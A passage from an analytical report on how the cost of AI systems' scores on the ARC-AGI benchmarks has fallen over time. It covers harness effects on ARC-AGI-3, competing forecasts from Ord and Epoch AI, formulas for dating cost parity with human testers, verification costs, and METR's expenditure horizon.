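| Medium | 38.6% | $874 | 98.4% | $351 |
| High | 54.8% | $740 | 99.9% | $342 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $678 | 98.4% | $330 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $475 | 98.6% | $315 |

In the Provider Adapter harness, every step up in reasoning lowered the cost, and the maximum setting was 26% cheaper than no reasoning. In the Standard harness, raising reasoning from medium to maximum nearly halved the cost and added 24 points to the score.

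The likely reason is that the total cost depends on the number of actions as well as the cost of each. Every action needs another call to the model, which has to process the state of the game again. Suppose a model costs $1 per action and needs 300 actions to finish a game. If it costs $2 per action but figures out the game sooner and needs only 100 actions, the total falls from $300 to $200.

ARC Prize doesn't give action counts for each setting, so this explanation is an inference. But in the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its maximum setting took on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. A model that gets stuck can take five times as many actions as the human baseline before the foundation stops it, so a failed level can use about ten times as many actions as one that Astra solves. The scores can't show whether the explanation is right, because once a model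 uses about 13% fewer actions than the human on a level, using even fewer doesn't raise its score.

The two lowest settings in the Standard harness don't fit the pattern, and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. The low setting may have cost less than medium because the model failed earlier. The levels come in sequence, so a model that gets stuck on an early one spends nothing on later ones. More surprisingly, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little. That may be because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which the Standard harness can carry forward to the next turn.

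### The same model in two harnesses

The Standard harness passes on only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. At the high setting, switching Astra from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter, with no change to the model itself, raised its score from 54.8% to 99.9% and cut its cost by more than half.

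OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes this to two features of the official harness. After each action, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind those moves. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame of the game has 4,096 cells, so about 40 frames would reach that limit.

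OpenAI turned on two settings that it also uses in its own products. One retains the model's reasoning between turns, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol no longer had to work out the game from scratch at every turn. Its score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens.

The cost may not have fallen sixfold, because customers also pay for input, and OpenAI gives no dollar figures. ARC Prize later counted all the tokens Astra used on games that Astra solved in both harnesses, and found that it used 49% fewer with the Provider Adapter.

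Sol's score with the new settings comes from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% comes from the Semi-Private set, so The Decoder's report that Sol had moved ahead compares scores on different games. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% on the Semi-Private set. If the same ratio held with the new settings, Sol would score about 22% on the Semi-Private set, still behind Opus 5.

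Chollet accepted most of OpenAI's argument. In his response, which The Decoder quotes, he allowed general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and weren't developed for ARC-AGI-3. He ruled out harnesses built for the test or containing knowledge of its format. He also conceded that giving each provider its own settings makes comparisons between providers less equal. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both harnesses.

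ARC Prize had reason to be strict about harnesses, because a harness can contain much of the solution to one game and be useless for another. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one public game without a special harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

A cost curve that mixes results from the two harnesses would make a change in test conditions look like technical progress. The Standard results are better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter results are better for estimating what a buyer would pay, because a customer can use the same settings.

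### Cheaper results on the public games

Some developers have reported much lower costs than Astra's on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists the following entries among others.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score on the public games | Whole run | Per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | Vision - Continual Learning v1 | 63.1% | $4,788 | $192 |
| 1 July | OPINE-World | 78.4% | $1,040 | $42 |
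| 9 July | NOOA | 85.1% | $332 | $13 |
| 15 July | baseline1 | 99.0% | $400 | $16 |
| 19 July | Retrodict | 99.9% | $654 | $26 |

The cost of scoring at least 63% fell 14-fold in under eight weeks, to about what ARC Prize paid a human tester. Several of these systems have a language model write a program that imitates the game. The baseline1 system checks its program and then uses it to plan moves. Once the program is right, the system can try thousands of moves in it for almost nothing, whereas reasoning in text costs money for every token.

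These results don't yet show that a system can do well on ARC-AGI-3 cheaply. The developers reported the scores themselves, and they could study the games while building their software. The foundation has released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, so a high public score may mean little. Running the program-writing method on the hidden games would show whether it is as cheap on games nobody has seen before.

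### Do running costs hold back new abilities?

Toby Ord argues that many recent gains in AI came from using more computation for each answer. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it has to pay for a longer answer every time someone asks a question. If he is right, new abilities will be too expensive for most people when they first appear.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model he assumes it was built on. He separated how much better the reasoning model did with the same number of tokens from how much more it gained by using up to 30 times as many. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the first gain was 6 points and the second was 28, so longer reasoning accounted for 82% of the improvement. The share was 63% on GPQA Diamond and 92% on the AIME mathematics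 test. These results cover one pair of models from one company, and two researchers at Epoch AI had estimated the share at only about half.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord then estimated what agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, cost per hour of human work replaced. He used a chart from METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of software task, in human working time, at which an agent fails half the time. OpenAI's o3 cost $40 per hour at its most economical task length and $350 for the longest tasks it could manage, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Ord concluded that practical use would fall further behind what the best agents can do. However, METR had apparently estimated the cost of OpenAI's models from o1's prices, and Ord suspects that the true costs are several times lower. ARC Prize's cost estimate for o3-preview had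 the same problem, because it also used another model's prices.

In February 2026 Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* It agrees that the hardest new tasks take a lot of computation at first, but objects that Ord's agent data include only models that were the best available when they came out, so the data can't show how cheap the same ability becomes later. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. That December, GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach about the same score. The cost fell about threefold, even though GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive.

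Overall, Epoch AI estimates that costs fall "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year. At the higher rate, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI adds that small models trained on the answers of large ones tend to be more brittle than their test scores suggest, so the real fall may be slower.

Ord describes the frontier cost and Epoch AI describes the fixed-score cost, and one can rise while the other falls. They differ on how long buyers have to wait.

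Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a different objection, that an agent's bill may rise because it is doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. It estimates that the best models complete tasks at the limit METR measures for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen.

### What the ARC-AGI record says about the dispute

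Ord made a forecast that can be checked against the ARC-AGI-1 results. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he noted that the larger o3-preview run cost about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person would do a task for $3. He assumed that each year better algorithms would cut the computation needed threefold and computing would become 1.4 times cheaper. Together, these would lower the cost about fourfold a year, or a thousandfold in about five years. He guessed that AI would beat o3-preview's score at a person's cost per task in less than six years.

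In February 2026, about 14 months after the o3-preview result, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% at $1.88 per task. Ord's upper limit holds, but his central estimate of the time needed was about four times too long. He based that estimate on ordinary improvement in algorithms and chips, but much of o3-preview's cost came from repeated attempts that better models didn't need.

Epoch AI's rate would also have been too slow for the larger run, because a thousandfold fall in cost takes three years at 10-fold a year and more than four at 5-fold. The rate fits the smaller run better. It implies that a fall from $27 to $3 would take 11 to 16 months, and Claude Opus 4.5 got below $3 after 11 months.

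There is little evidence that more computation produced the gains on ARC-AGI-3. In the Standard harness, Astra cost 2.6 times as much to run as GPT-5.5 and scored 62 points higher. OpenAI had earlier increased its spending on o3-preview 170-fold to gain 12 points. Unless Astra's tokens were far cheaper than GPT-5.5's, most of its improvement must have come from something other than more computation, which could just as easily be training on similar games as better general reasoning. The Decoder considers targeted training a plausible cause of Opus 5's jump, which Anthropic has not explained.

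Ord's point about the first price still holds. Astra's games cost far more than human labour, not 3% of it. A tester took about ten minutes per game, which would cost only $20 even at a software engineer's rate of $120 per hour. But ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, so its newest test will almost always make machines look expensive. Redwood Research's figure is probably closer to what an employer would find on ordinary software work.

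### From first success to cheap success

For the grid puzzles, one can measure how long it took for the cost of an initially expensive score to fall below $2 per task. Two dollars is slightly less than ARC Prize's lowest estimate of what a person would cost per task on either test.

| Test | Minimum score | First run to reach it | First run under $2 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% | o3-preview, $27 | Claude Opus 4.5, $1.47 | 11 months |
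| ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | o3-preview, $4,560 | Claude Opus 4.6, $1.88 | about 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 72.9% | Land's combination, about $39 | GPT-5.5, $1.87 | at most 4 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | Gemini 3 Deep Think, $13.62 | GPT-5.5, $1.87 | about 2 months |

The systems are those whose costs appear in the earlier tables, and a cheap model that is missing from them could shorten a delay.

Measuring the delay in months has an advantage over measuring how many times the price fell, because the delay hardly depends on the disputed price of o3-preview. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum comment, compares Gemini 3 Pro's 75% at $0.49 with o3-preview's 75% at $200, a fall of about 400-fold. If o3-preview's price is instead $27, the current estimate, the fall is only 55-fold. The delay is 11 months with either price.

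High scores became cheaper faster on the second test than on the first. The fairest comparison is between the smaller o3-preview run on ARC-AGI-1 and Land's system on ARC-AGI-2, which started at similar prices. Matching the o3-preview score became about 20 times cheaper in 11 months, and matching Land's became about 20 times cheaper in no more than four. High scores also came sooner after release with each new test, taking five years on ARC-AGI-1, less than one year on ARC-AGI-2 and about five months on ARC-AGI-3.

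Two tests are too few to establish a trend, and the comparison favours the second because Land built his system from models already on sale, while OpenAI's o3-preview was unreleased. The next delay could also be longer if computing power becomes scarce. Epoch AI expects that a shortage would raise the price of the most capable models, although it thinks smaller ones would soon match them.

ARC Prize published Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 on 3 September 2026. The record score cost $342 per game, which would have to fall another 19- to 27-fold to match what the foundation paid its human testers.

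## Turning a cost curve into a date

If the cost of the record run on ARC-AGI-3 falls tenfold a year from September 2026, it will match what the ARC Prize Foundation paid its human testers between December 2027 and February 2028. That date comes from a short calculation. A cost that starts at C₀ and falls by a factor of k each year is C₀ ÷ kᵗ after t years. It therefore reaches a target cost C* after

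wait in years = ln(C₀ ÷ C*) ÷ ln(k)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Toby Ord's forecast for ARC-AGI-1, a thousandfold fall at about fourfold a year, has the same form.

The predicted date depends on the logarithms of the inputs, so large errors in the inputs cause fairly modest errors in the date. If the cost falls tenfold a year, a starting cost that is ten times too high delays the predicted date by one year, and so does a target that is ten times too low. Raising k, the factor by which the cost falls each year, from 5 to 10 shortens any predicted wait by 30%.

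### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if k stays constant. Epoch AI found that, on other tests, the cost of reaching a given score fell much more slowly two years after a model first reached it than at the start. A forecaster who applies the early rate throughout will therefore predict dates that are too early for distant targets.

The test and the score also have to stay the same. In March 2025 ARC Prize estimated that the smaller o3-preview configuration, which scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, would score about 4% on ARC-AGI-2 at the same cost. Nobody could have used costs on ARC-AGI-1 to predict when a good score on ARC-AGI-2 would become affordable, because no starting cost for such a score existed yet.

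Finally, something has to change when the cost reaches C*. Forecasters often set C* at the price of a human solver, since an employer who already pays people for a job could save money by switching to AI below that price. But Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that many problems AI could automate still cost more than society is willing to pay. Each of those problems has its own C*. If nobody does a job today because people are too expensive, AI has to become much cheaper than a person before anyone will pay for it to do that job.

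### What a person costs

ARC Prize said in December 2024 that it had paid people roughly $5 per task to solve ARC-AGI puzzles. This matches the bonus its ARC-AGI-2 testers received for each puzzle they solved. The $17 figure that ARC Prize published three months later also includes a share of the testers' show-up fee.

The $17 seems to be the cost per correct answer, whereas an AI system's cost per task also covers its wrong answers. A tester who spends 300 seconds on each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle tries 18 in a 90-minute session and, at the average success rate of 60%, solves about 11. The show-up fee of $115 to $150 then comes to between $11 and $14 per solved puzzle, and the bonus raises the total to between $16 and $19, a range that includes the $17.

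Vahdati and colleagues' figure of $0.30 to $0.60 covers one or two minutes' pay at $18 an hour, but not recruitment or failed attempts. One or two minutes is too long for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, which takes a person about 30 seconds, and too short for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Five minutes at the same wage costs $1.50, or $2.50 per correct answer if people solve 60% of the puzzles. This is within the $2 to $5 that ARC Prize believes to be the true limit, so the two sources disagree less than it appears from their published figures.

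The survey says that even the most efficient leading models cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort, but that range seems to come from GPT-5.2 Pro alone. Its cost of $11.64 is 19 to 39 times the human cost of $0.30 to $0.60, while Claude Opus 4.6, at $1.88, costs only 3 to 6 times as much as a human.

The energy comparison by Vahdati and colleagues is even harder to believe. They estimate that a person uses 2,400 joules per task and that AI uses a million to ten million times as much. A million times 2,400 joules is 667 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $67 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A provider that sold answers for $11.64 would lose about $55 on each one from electricity alone. At best, the comparison fits something like the larger o3-preview run.

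A human price also needs a matching score, and reported human scores vary. ARC Prize listed an average human score of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2025, while Vahdati and colleagues cite a study in which paid online workers averaged 77% on the public tasks. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the 98% that ARC Prize lists for its human panel came from one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. The post also points out that ARC-AGI-2 testers had a fixed amount of time rather than a fixed number of puzzles, so they could earn the most by skipping the hard ones. Testers who spent longer on hard puzzles might have scored higher, but at a higher price per puzzle.

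The smaller o3-preview run's 75.7% is a fairer match for an average person than the larger run's 87.5%, which is more than most people would score.

An earlier version of *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* claimed that AI had already overtaken people on cost, because GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 for $1.90 per task. That works out to $3.59 per correct answer, which is cheaper than a person at $17 or $5, but more than the $2.50 that working time alone would cost.

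### A forecast from December 2024

The table shows when a forecaster in December 2024 would have expected each of the two o3-preview scores to cost $5 per task. It covers four assumed annual decline factors, all within the range that researchers have estimated for other tests.

| Annual decline factor | 87.5%, from $4,560 | Predicted date | 75.7%, from $27 | Predicted date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
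| 5 | 4.2 years | March 2029 | 1.0 years | January 2026 |
| 10 | 3.0 years | December 2027 | 0.7 years | September 2025 |
| 50 | 1.7 years | September 2026 | 0.4 years | May 2025 |
| 200 | 1.3 years | April 2026 | 0.3 years | April 2025 |
| **What happened** | **1.1 years** | **February 2026** | **0.7 years** | **September 2025** |

No single rate fits both scores. For the higher score, every prediction was too late, and the two slower rates were off by about two and three years. For the lower score, the tenfold rate was almost exactly right and the faster ones were too early.

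Claude Opus 4.6 was the first system with a published cost to score at least 87.5% for under $5. GPT-5.2 Pro had passed that score in December 2025, but at $11.64. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* listed a verified score of 86.2% for the standard version, GPT-5.2 Thinking, which is about one puzzle short of 87.5% on a set of 100. That version probably cost well below $5 on ARC-AGI-1, since it cost only $1.90 per task on the harder test. If the minimum score had been 86%, the wait would have been 12 months instead of 14.

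Claude Opus 4.5 was the first single model to qualify for 75.7%, in November 2025, but a system by Eric Pang had qualified about two months earlier. *arc_agi*, a code repository that includes his account of the work, gives a score of 77.1% on the Semi-Private tasks at $2.56 per task. Vahdati and colleagues list $3.97 for this result, but that is probably his cost on ARC-AGI-2. In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) described Pang's entry as already on the leaderboard on 17 September 2025. Berman's rival entry, described in *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, scored slightly higher but cost more than $5.

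Pang's figure of $2.56 per task may exclude the cost of preparation. Before the test, his system built a library of 538 programs by attempting 1,000 public training puzzles, requesting one program for each. On the test, it requested ten programs for each of 100 puzzles, so the preparation took about as many requests as the test. If the published figure excludes the preparation, the full cost was about $5.12 per task, just above the target. Someone with more puzzles to solve could spread the preparation cost over all of them.

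A cheap system may have passed 75.7% before o3-preview did. When ARC Prize announced the o3-preview results, it mentioned that a large ensemble of low-compute Kaggle entries could score 81% on the Private set. It gave no cost and did not explain how the ensemble chose its answers. At the $0.25 per task that the foundation lists for the ARChitects' entry, 20 such entries would cost $5 per task. The result doesn't count here because the Private set contains different tasks, but it suggests that a determined buyer could have got a similar score for less than the $27 of the smaller run.

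A forecaster at the time would also have had worse starting figures than those in the table, because ARC Prize had not yet published a cost for the larger run. By May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* put the two runs at $200 and $20,000 per task. If costs fall tenfold a year, the wait with those figures rises from 0.7 to 1.6 years for the lower score and from 3.0 to 3.6 years for the higher score.

### Why the same history gives such different rates

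The formula can also run backwards, from an observed wait to the annual decline factor that would explain it.

| Score | First system under $5 | Wait | Rate needed to reach $5 | Rate needed to reach its actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.7% | Pang's system, $2.56 | 0.74 years | 10 | 24 |
| 75.7%, single models only | Claude Opus 4.5, $1.47 | 0.93 years | 6 | 23 |
| 87.5% | Claude Opus 4.6, $1.88 | 1.13 years | about 400 | about 1,000 |

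The last two columns differ because costs fall in steps. The first system to get below $5 cost well under that, so the rate needed to reach $5 understates how fast costs fell. The rates calculated from the actual costs of Pang's system and Claude Opus 4.5 are almost the same.

The rates for the two scores also differ because one started from 170 times the cost of the other, while both waits were about a year. When the wait is exactly one year, k equals C₀ ÷ C*, so for the same C*, a 170-fold difference in starting cost produces a 170-fold difference in k. The very high rate for 87.5% therefore mostly reflects how much OpenAI spent on the first run.

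A forecaster could have allowed for this in December 2024, because ARC Prize had published the number of samples. If a better model soon made the extra samples unnecessary, the cost would only have to fall from $27 to $5, which would take 1.05 years if costs fell 5-fold a year. It actually took 1.13 years.

The weak point of this correction is the word "soon", which requires a prediction that some model will score 87.5% in an ordinary run within about a year. Nothing in the cost data supports that prediction. It has to come from a forecast of how fast models improve, which is what many people hope to get from the cost curve.

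Better software can cause a step as well. Vahdati and colleagues report that Grok 4, the model Pang used, scored 66.7% by itself at $1.01 per task. Pang's library of reusable programs added about ten points for $1.55 more. It also let him request only ten programs per puzzle, while the earlier Berman system he used as a model requested up to 500. A forecaster who followed only the price of tokens would have missed this improvement.

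### Chollet's forecast

When Chollet announced the o3-preview results for ARC Prize, he expected performance per dollar to improve dramatically "over the next few months and years". He advised readers to plan for AI with these abilities to compete with human work on cost "within a fairly short timeline".

He was right about the puzzles themselves. The cost of the lower score fell below his figure of $5 in nine months, and the cost of the higher score did so in about 14. The costs fell below even one minute's pay at the median wage, $0.30, after 12 months for the lower score and 19 months for the higher.

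Chollet's forecast is hard to grade because he named no date, score or price, and it would have looked right even if the fall had taken three years. Ord's forecast was much too late, but he stated his assumptions, so readers can see which ones failed. Chollet's "human work" also covers more than grid puzzles, and the cost of solving a puzzle doesn't show whether AI could do other jobs as cheaply. A year later, Chollet and colleagues expected the existing technology to take another 5 to 10 years to spread, even within businesses.

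By then Chollet and colleagues had also become more cautious about cost. The ARC Prize Foundation's Grand Prize requires a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 within Kaggle's limit of about 42 cents per task. They judged that reaching this accuracy now depended mainly on engineering, but that reaching this efficiency still needed "fundamental science and new ideas".

Three months later, GPT-5.5 reached 85.0% at $1.87 per task. The cost would have to fall another 4.5-fold to reach 42 cents, which would take about eight months if it fell tenfold a year. The prize requires an open system that works without internet access, so results from cheap commercial models can't establish whether Chollet and colleagues were right. But the cost of a score near 85% fell sevenfold between February and April 2026, so their caution about efficiency looks excessive for the market as a whole.

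### Cost in published timeline models

The costs in the best-known models of AI timelines are usually for training a system or for the computation needed to run it across the economy. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, estimates when a developer could afford to train an AI system that transforms the economy. She first estimated how much computation the training would take, partly by comparison with the human brain. She then assumed that better algorithms would reduce that amount, that chips would deliver more computation per dollar and that developers would spend more on their largest projects. The forecast date is when the budget would buy enough computation. A lower price per answer doesn't directly bring that date closer.

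Epoch AI's GATE (2025), a model of how automation affects economic growth, treats running costs more directly by dividing computation between training AI systems and running them. In the model, AI can therefore be capable of a task while the economy still lacks the computation to automate it everywhere.

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast in 2025 when AI would surpass the best human programmers. The forecast included extra time for such a system to become cheap and fast enough to run in large numbers. The group's 2026 updates rely mainly on METR's measurements of the length of software tasks AI can complete.

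None of these models uses the cost of ARC-AGI tasks as a main input, and adding it would be difficult. GATE, for example, requires an estimate of how much computation AI needs to do work throughout the economy. An ARC-AGI cost is a price in dollars for solving one kind of puzzle, and nobody has established how to convert that price into such an estimate. The rate at which the cost falls might be more useful than the cost itself, but on ARC-AGI-1 alone the implied rate ranges from 6-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

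### Giving a range of dates

No single k or human price is clearly right, so a forecaster should show how the date changes with each. Past results on ARC-AGI-1 give some idea of how much the choice of human price matters. The table shows when a system with a known cost first reached each price.

| Human price per task | What it covers | 75.7% | 87.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | Show-up fee and bonus | September 2025 | December 2025 |
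| $5 | Bonus only | September 2025 | February 2026 |
| $2 | ARC Prize's lowest estimate | November 2025 | February 2026 |
| $0.60 | Two minutes at the median wage | December 2025 | February 2026 |
| $0.30 | One minute at the median wage | December 2025 | July 2026 |

The highest price is 57 times the lowest. If costs fell tenfold a year, the formula would put the dates for those two prices 21 months apart, but the actual gap was three months for the lower score and seven for the higher. Each new model cut costs so much that they often fell below several of these prices at once. The dispute over what a person costs has therefore had little effect on the date so far, though it would matter more if costs fell slowly.

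A floor on cost could matter too. A system has to read the task and write out an answer, and on ARC-AGI-3 it has to do so for every move. If part of the cost, F, never falls and only the rest shrinks by a factor of k each year, the formula becomes

wait in years = ln((C₀ − F) ÷ (C* − F)) ÷ ln(k)

If the floor is at or above the target, the cost never reaches the target. For the grid puzzles, any floor is far below the human price. Writing out the largest possible answer grid costs about a twentieth of a cent at the token price of DeepSeek's model, and even that cost can drop because token prices can still fall.

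The question is still open for ARC-AGI-3. The next table starts from GPT-6 Astra's cost of $342 per game on 3 September 2026. The first target is $17.78, which ARC Prize paid a tester for a completed game. The second is $3, the price of ten minutes at $18 an hour. The last row adds an invented cost floor of $2 to show its effect.

| Target | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 30 | k = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
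| $17.78 | July 2028 | December 2027 | July 2027 | March 2027 |
| $3 | August 2029 | September 2028 | January 2028 | July 2027 |
| $3, with a $2 floor | April 2030 | March 2029 | May 2028 | October 2027 |

The floor delays the $3 target by two to eight months but would delay the $17.78 target by less than a month. A forecaster can therefore ignore a small floor unless the target is close to it.

The rates of 5 and 10 come from studies of the cost per finished task. The rate of 30 is closer to what researchers found for newly reached scores, and 200 is near the fast end of the estimates for token prices. Since Astra's score is new, July 2027 to January 2028 is a reasonable central range for the two targets without a floor. This range assumes that the cost of a near-perfect score falls at a steady rate, but costs on the first two tests fell in steps.

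The delays on those tests suggest a date at least as early. High scores on the grid puzzles were expensive at first and took 2 to 14 months to become cheaper than paying a person. If ARC-AGI-3 follows the same pattern, its cost will fall below the human price between November 2026 and November 2027. This forecast is weak because it rests on only four delays from two tests, neither of which involves games.

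The first target in the table may already be within reach. If the method behind baseline1, which cost $16 per game on the public games, works as well on the hidden ones, all four dates for that target are too late. A forecaster should give this possibility its own probability rather than raise k to allow for it, because a higher k would also bring forward every later date.

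## Whether a low cost means wide deployment

A budget of $1 million would have bought about 220 answers to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at the price of the larger o3-preview run, and it buys 50 million at the $0.02 per task that DeepSeek's model costs. The two systems have almost the same score, so a forecaster who tracked only scores would have missed the change. This is the main argument for preferring cost as an indicator, because after a score has shown that a machine can do something once, the price determines who can use the ability and how often.

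Cost also keeps falling when scores are already close to the maximum. Between February and July 2026, the best verified score on ARC-AGI-1 stayed at about 98%, but the cost of scoring at least 87.5% fell from $0.52 to $0.02.

Scores near 100% are still useful if one looks at the failures. In a note on measures of AI ability, METR (2026) points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. But the Semi-Private set of ARC-AGI-1 has only 100 tasks. One mistake lowers a perfect score to 99%, so the test is too small to distinguish 99% reliability from 99.9%.

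### The case for watching scores

A cost curve covers only abilities that some system already has. In March 2026, no one could have predicted from the cost of solving grid puzzles that GPT-6 Astra would score 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 six months later.

Tracking cost may not be enough, because METR doubts that new models improve only by doing the same tasks as older ones for less money. It cites a finding by McFadyen and colleagues that newer models improve mainly by solving more kinds of task, more reliably, and less by becoming more efficient.

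Redwood Research argues that cost adds no delay beyond the time it takes to develop the ability. In METR's data on software tasks, the cost of a successful AI attempt, as a share of the human cost, is no higher for long tasks than for short ones. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled about every three months.

Ord worries that the opposite could happen and costs could grow faster than task lengths. If the best agents handled tasks three times as long each year but cost 4.5 times as much to run, their cost relative to people's would rise by half each year. Redwood Research found no such rise, which is a good reason to watch scores, at least in software.

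The cost comparison leaves out failed attempts, though. On tasks that a model completes half the time, a buyer pays for about two attempts per success, so an AI cost of 3% of the human cost becomes about 6%. That is still cheap, but checking which attempt succeeded may cost much more.

### Reliability, delay and computing capacity

DeepSeek's model solves 89% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. If a job needed ten such answers to all be right, the model would complete 31% of jobs. At 99% accuracy it would complete 90%. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model never notices them, so a model that can correct itself would do better. But longer tasks generally go wrong more often. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates time horizons by relating each agent's success to how long an expert needs for the task. The tasks an agent can complete 95% of the time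 are much shorter than those it completes half the time.

A model may also fail a puzzle that it has solved before. ARC Prize publishes DeepSeek's results on individual public tasks from ARC-AGI-2. The model solved 18 of the first 30 at its highest reasoning setting and 18 at the next one down, but only 15 at both settings.

The cost per task doesn't include waiting time either. The larger o3-preview run took 13.8 minutes per task. A buyer with 100 separate puzzles could run them all at once, but a job with 100 steps that each depended on the last would take 23 hours.

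A low price also doesn't guarantee enough computing for everyone who wants it. If $0.02 per puzzle just covers the rent of an Nvidia H200 chip at $3 an hour, the rate that *BDH-CQ* assumes, each puzzle takes 24 seconds of chip time. A billion puzzles a day would then require about 280,000 chips running around the clock. A sudden rise in demand could push the price back up.

### A two-cent answer with a five-dollar check

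Suppose a company pays $0.02 for each attempt by a model that is right 89% of the time, and pays a person $5 to check each answer. The checker catches every mistake, and the model tries again after each failure. Then

cost per correct answer = (cost of attempt + cost of check) ÷ share of attempts that succeed

This adds the cost of checking to a measure by Erol and colleagues, which METR describes. The measure divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success.

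| Change | Attempt | Check | Accuracy | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.02 | $5.00 | 89% | $5.64 |
| AI becomes ten times cheaper | $0.002 | $5.00 | 89% | $5.62 |
| AI becomes more accurate | $0.02 | $5.00 | 99% | $5.07 |
| Checking becomes ten times cheaper | $0.02 | $0.50 | 89% | $0.58 |

A tenfold cut in the AI price saves two cents. Better accuracy saves 57 cents, and cheaper checking saves about $5.

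Earlier price cuts lowered the total cost of a correct answer much more. With the same $5 check, a correct answer from the larger o3-preview run would have cost about $5,200. That total had fallen about 925-fold by July 2026, while the cost of the attempt alone had fallen 228,000-fold.

Cheap attempts save the most money where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. On an ARC puzzle, a checker without an answer key has to work out the rule, which is most of the work of solving it. If a person would solve the puzzle for $5, checking the model's answer costs about as much, so the company saves nothing by using the model. But if a person would charge $100 for a job and the check still costs $5, using the model costs an average of about $16 per job, including having a person redo the 11% of jobs it fails.

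A company can also skip checking the answers. Checking 100 answers costs $500 and catches 11 mistakes, or about $45 per mistake. If a mistake does less than $45 of damage, checking isn't worth it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that companies will skip checks more often as the cost of automation falls faster than the cost of human verification. High checking costs may therefore not slow deployment much, but unnoticed errors would accumulate.

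Software can do some of the checking, though not always cheaply. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compares the cost of generating false news articles with the cost of fact-checking them with an AI agent. The cheapest models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, and checking it cost over 20 cents. On average, roughly two-thirds of the checking cost was for web searches, which cheaper tokens don't make less expensive. The estimate uses the prices of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is much more expensive than the models that wrote the cheapest articles, so a cheaper checker would narrow the gap.

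*NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI and discovery, similarly finds that when checking ideas costs far more than generating them, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many ideas one can check. In the example above, $1,000 pays for 199 checked answers, or 200 if the model is free.

Even perfect automatic checking leaves the work of deciding what one wants. The ARC Prize Foundation has already done this for its puzzles, but a company with a new problem has to do it itself. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models the human effort on novel work that is hard to check as

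human effort = (novel share + checking share) × size of the job

If 20% of a 100-hour job is novel and another 10% is checking, people still have to work 30 hours. Automatic checks would remove the 10 hours of checking but not all of the other 20, because detecting a wrong answer doesn't provide the right one.

### METR's expenditure horizon

METR (2026) has proposed a measure that counts more of these costs, called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a human would improve something by the same amount. With a smaller budget the agent would achieve more, and with a larger one the human would. The measure depends on a pattern from earlier tests, in which agents found easy improvements quickly and then slowed down more than people did.

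METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model to a set level of performance as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors took 82 recorded steps to cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors. They had spent about 140 hours on six improvements that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the work behind every improvement, and raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. It settled on about 16 hours per 1% speed-up. At $150 an hour, that comes to $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

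Six AI models then worked alone from the 78th record, a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each could use 32 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days on model calls and experiments. METR re-ran the solutions because training times vary and a lucky run can look like an improvement.

The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvement. The two best models did better, but their results depend heavily on the assumed human cost.

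| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
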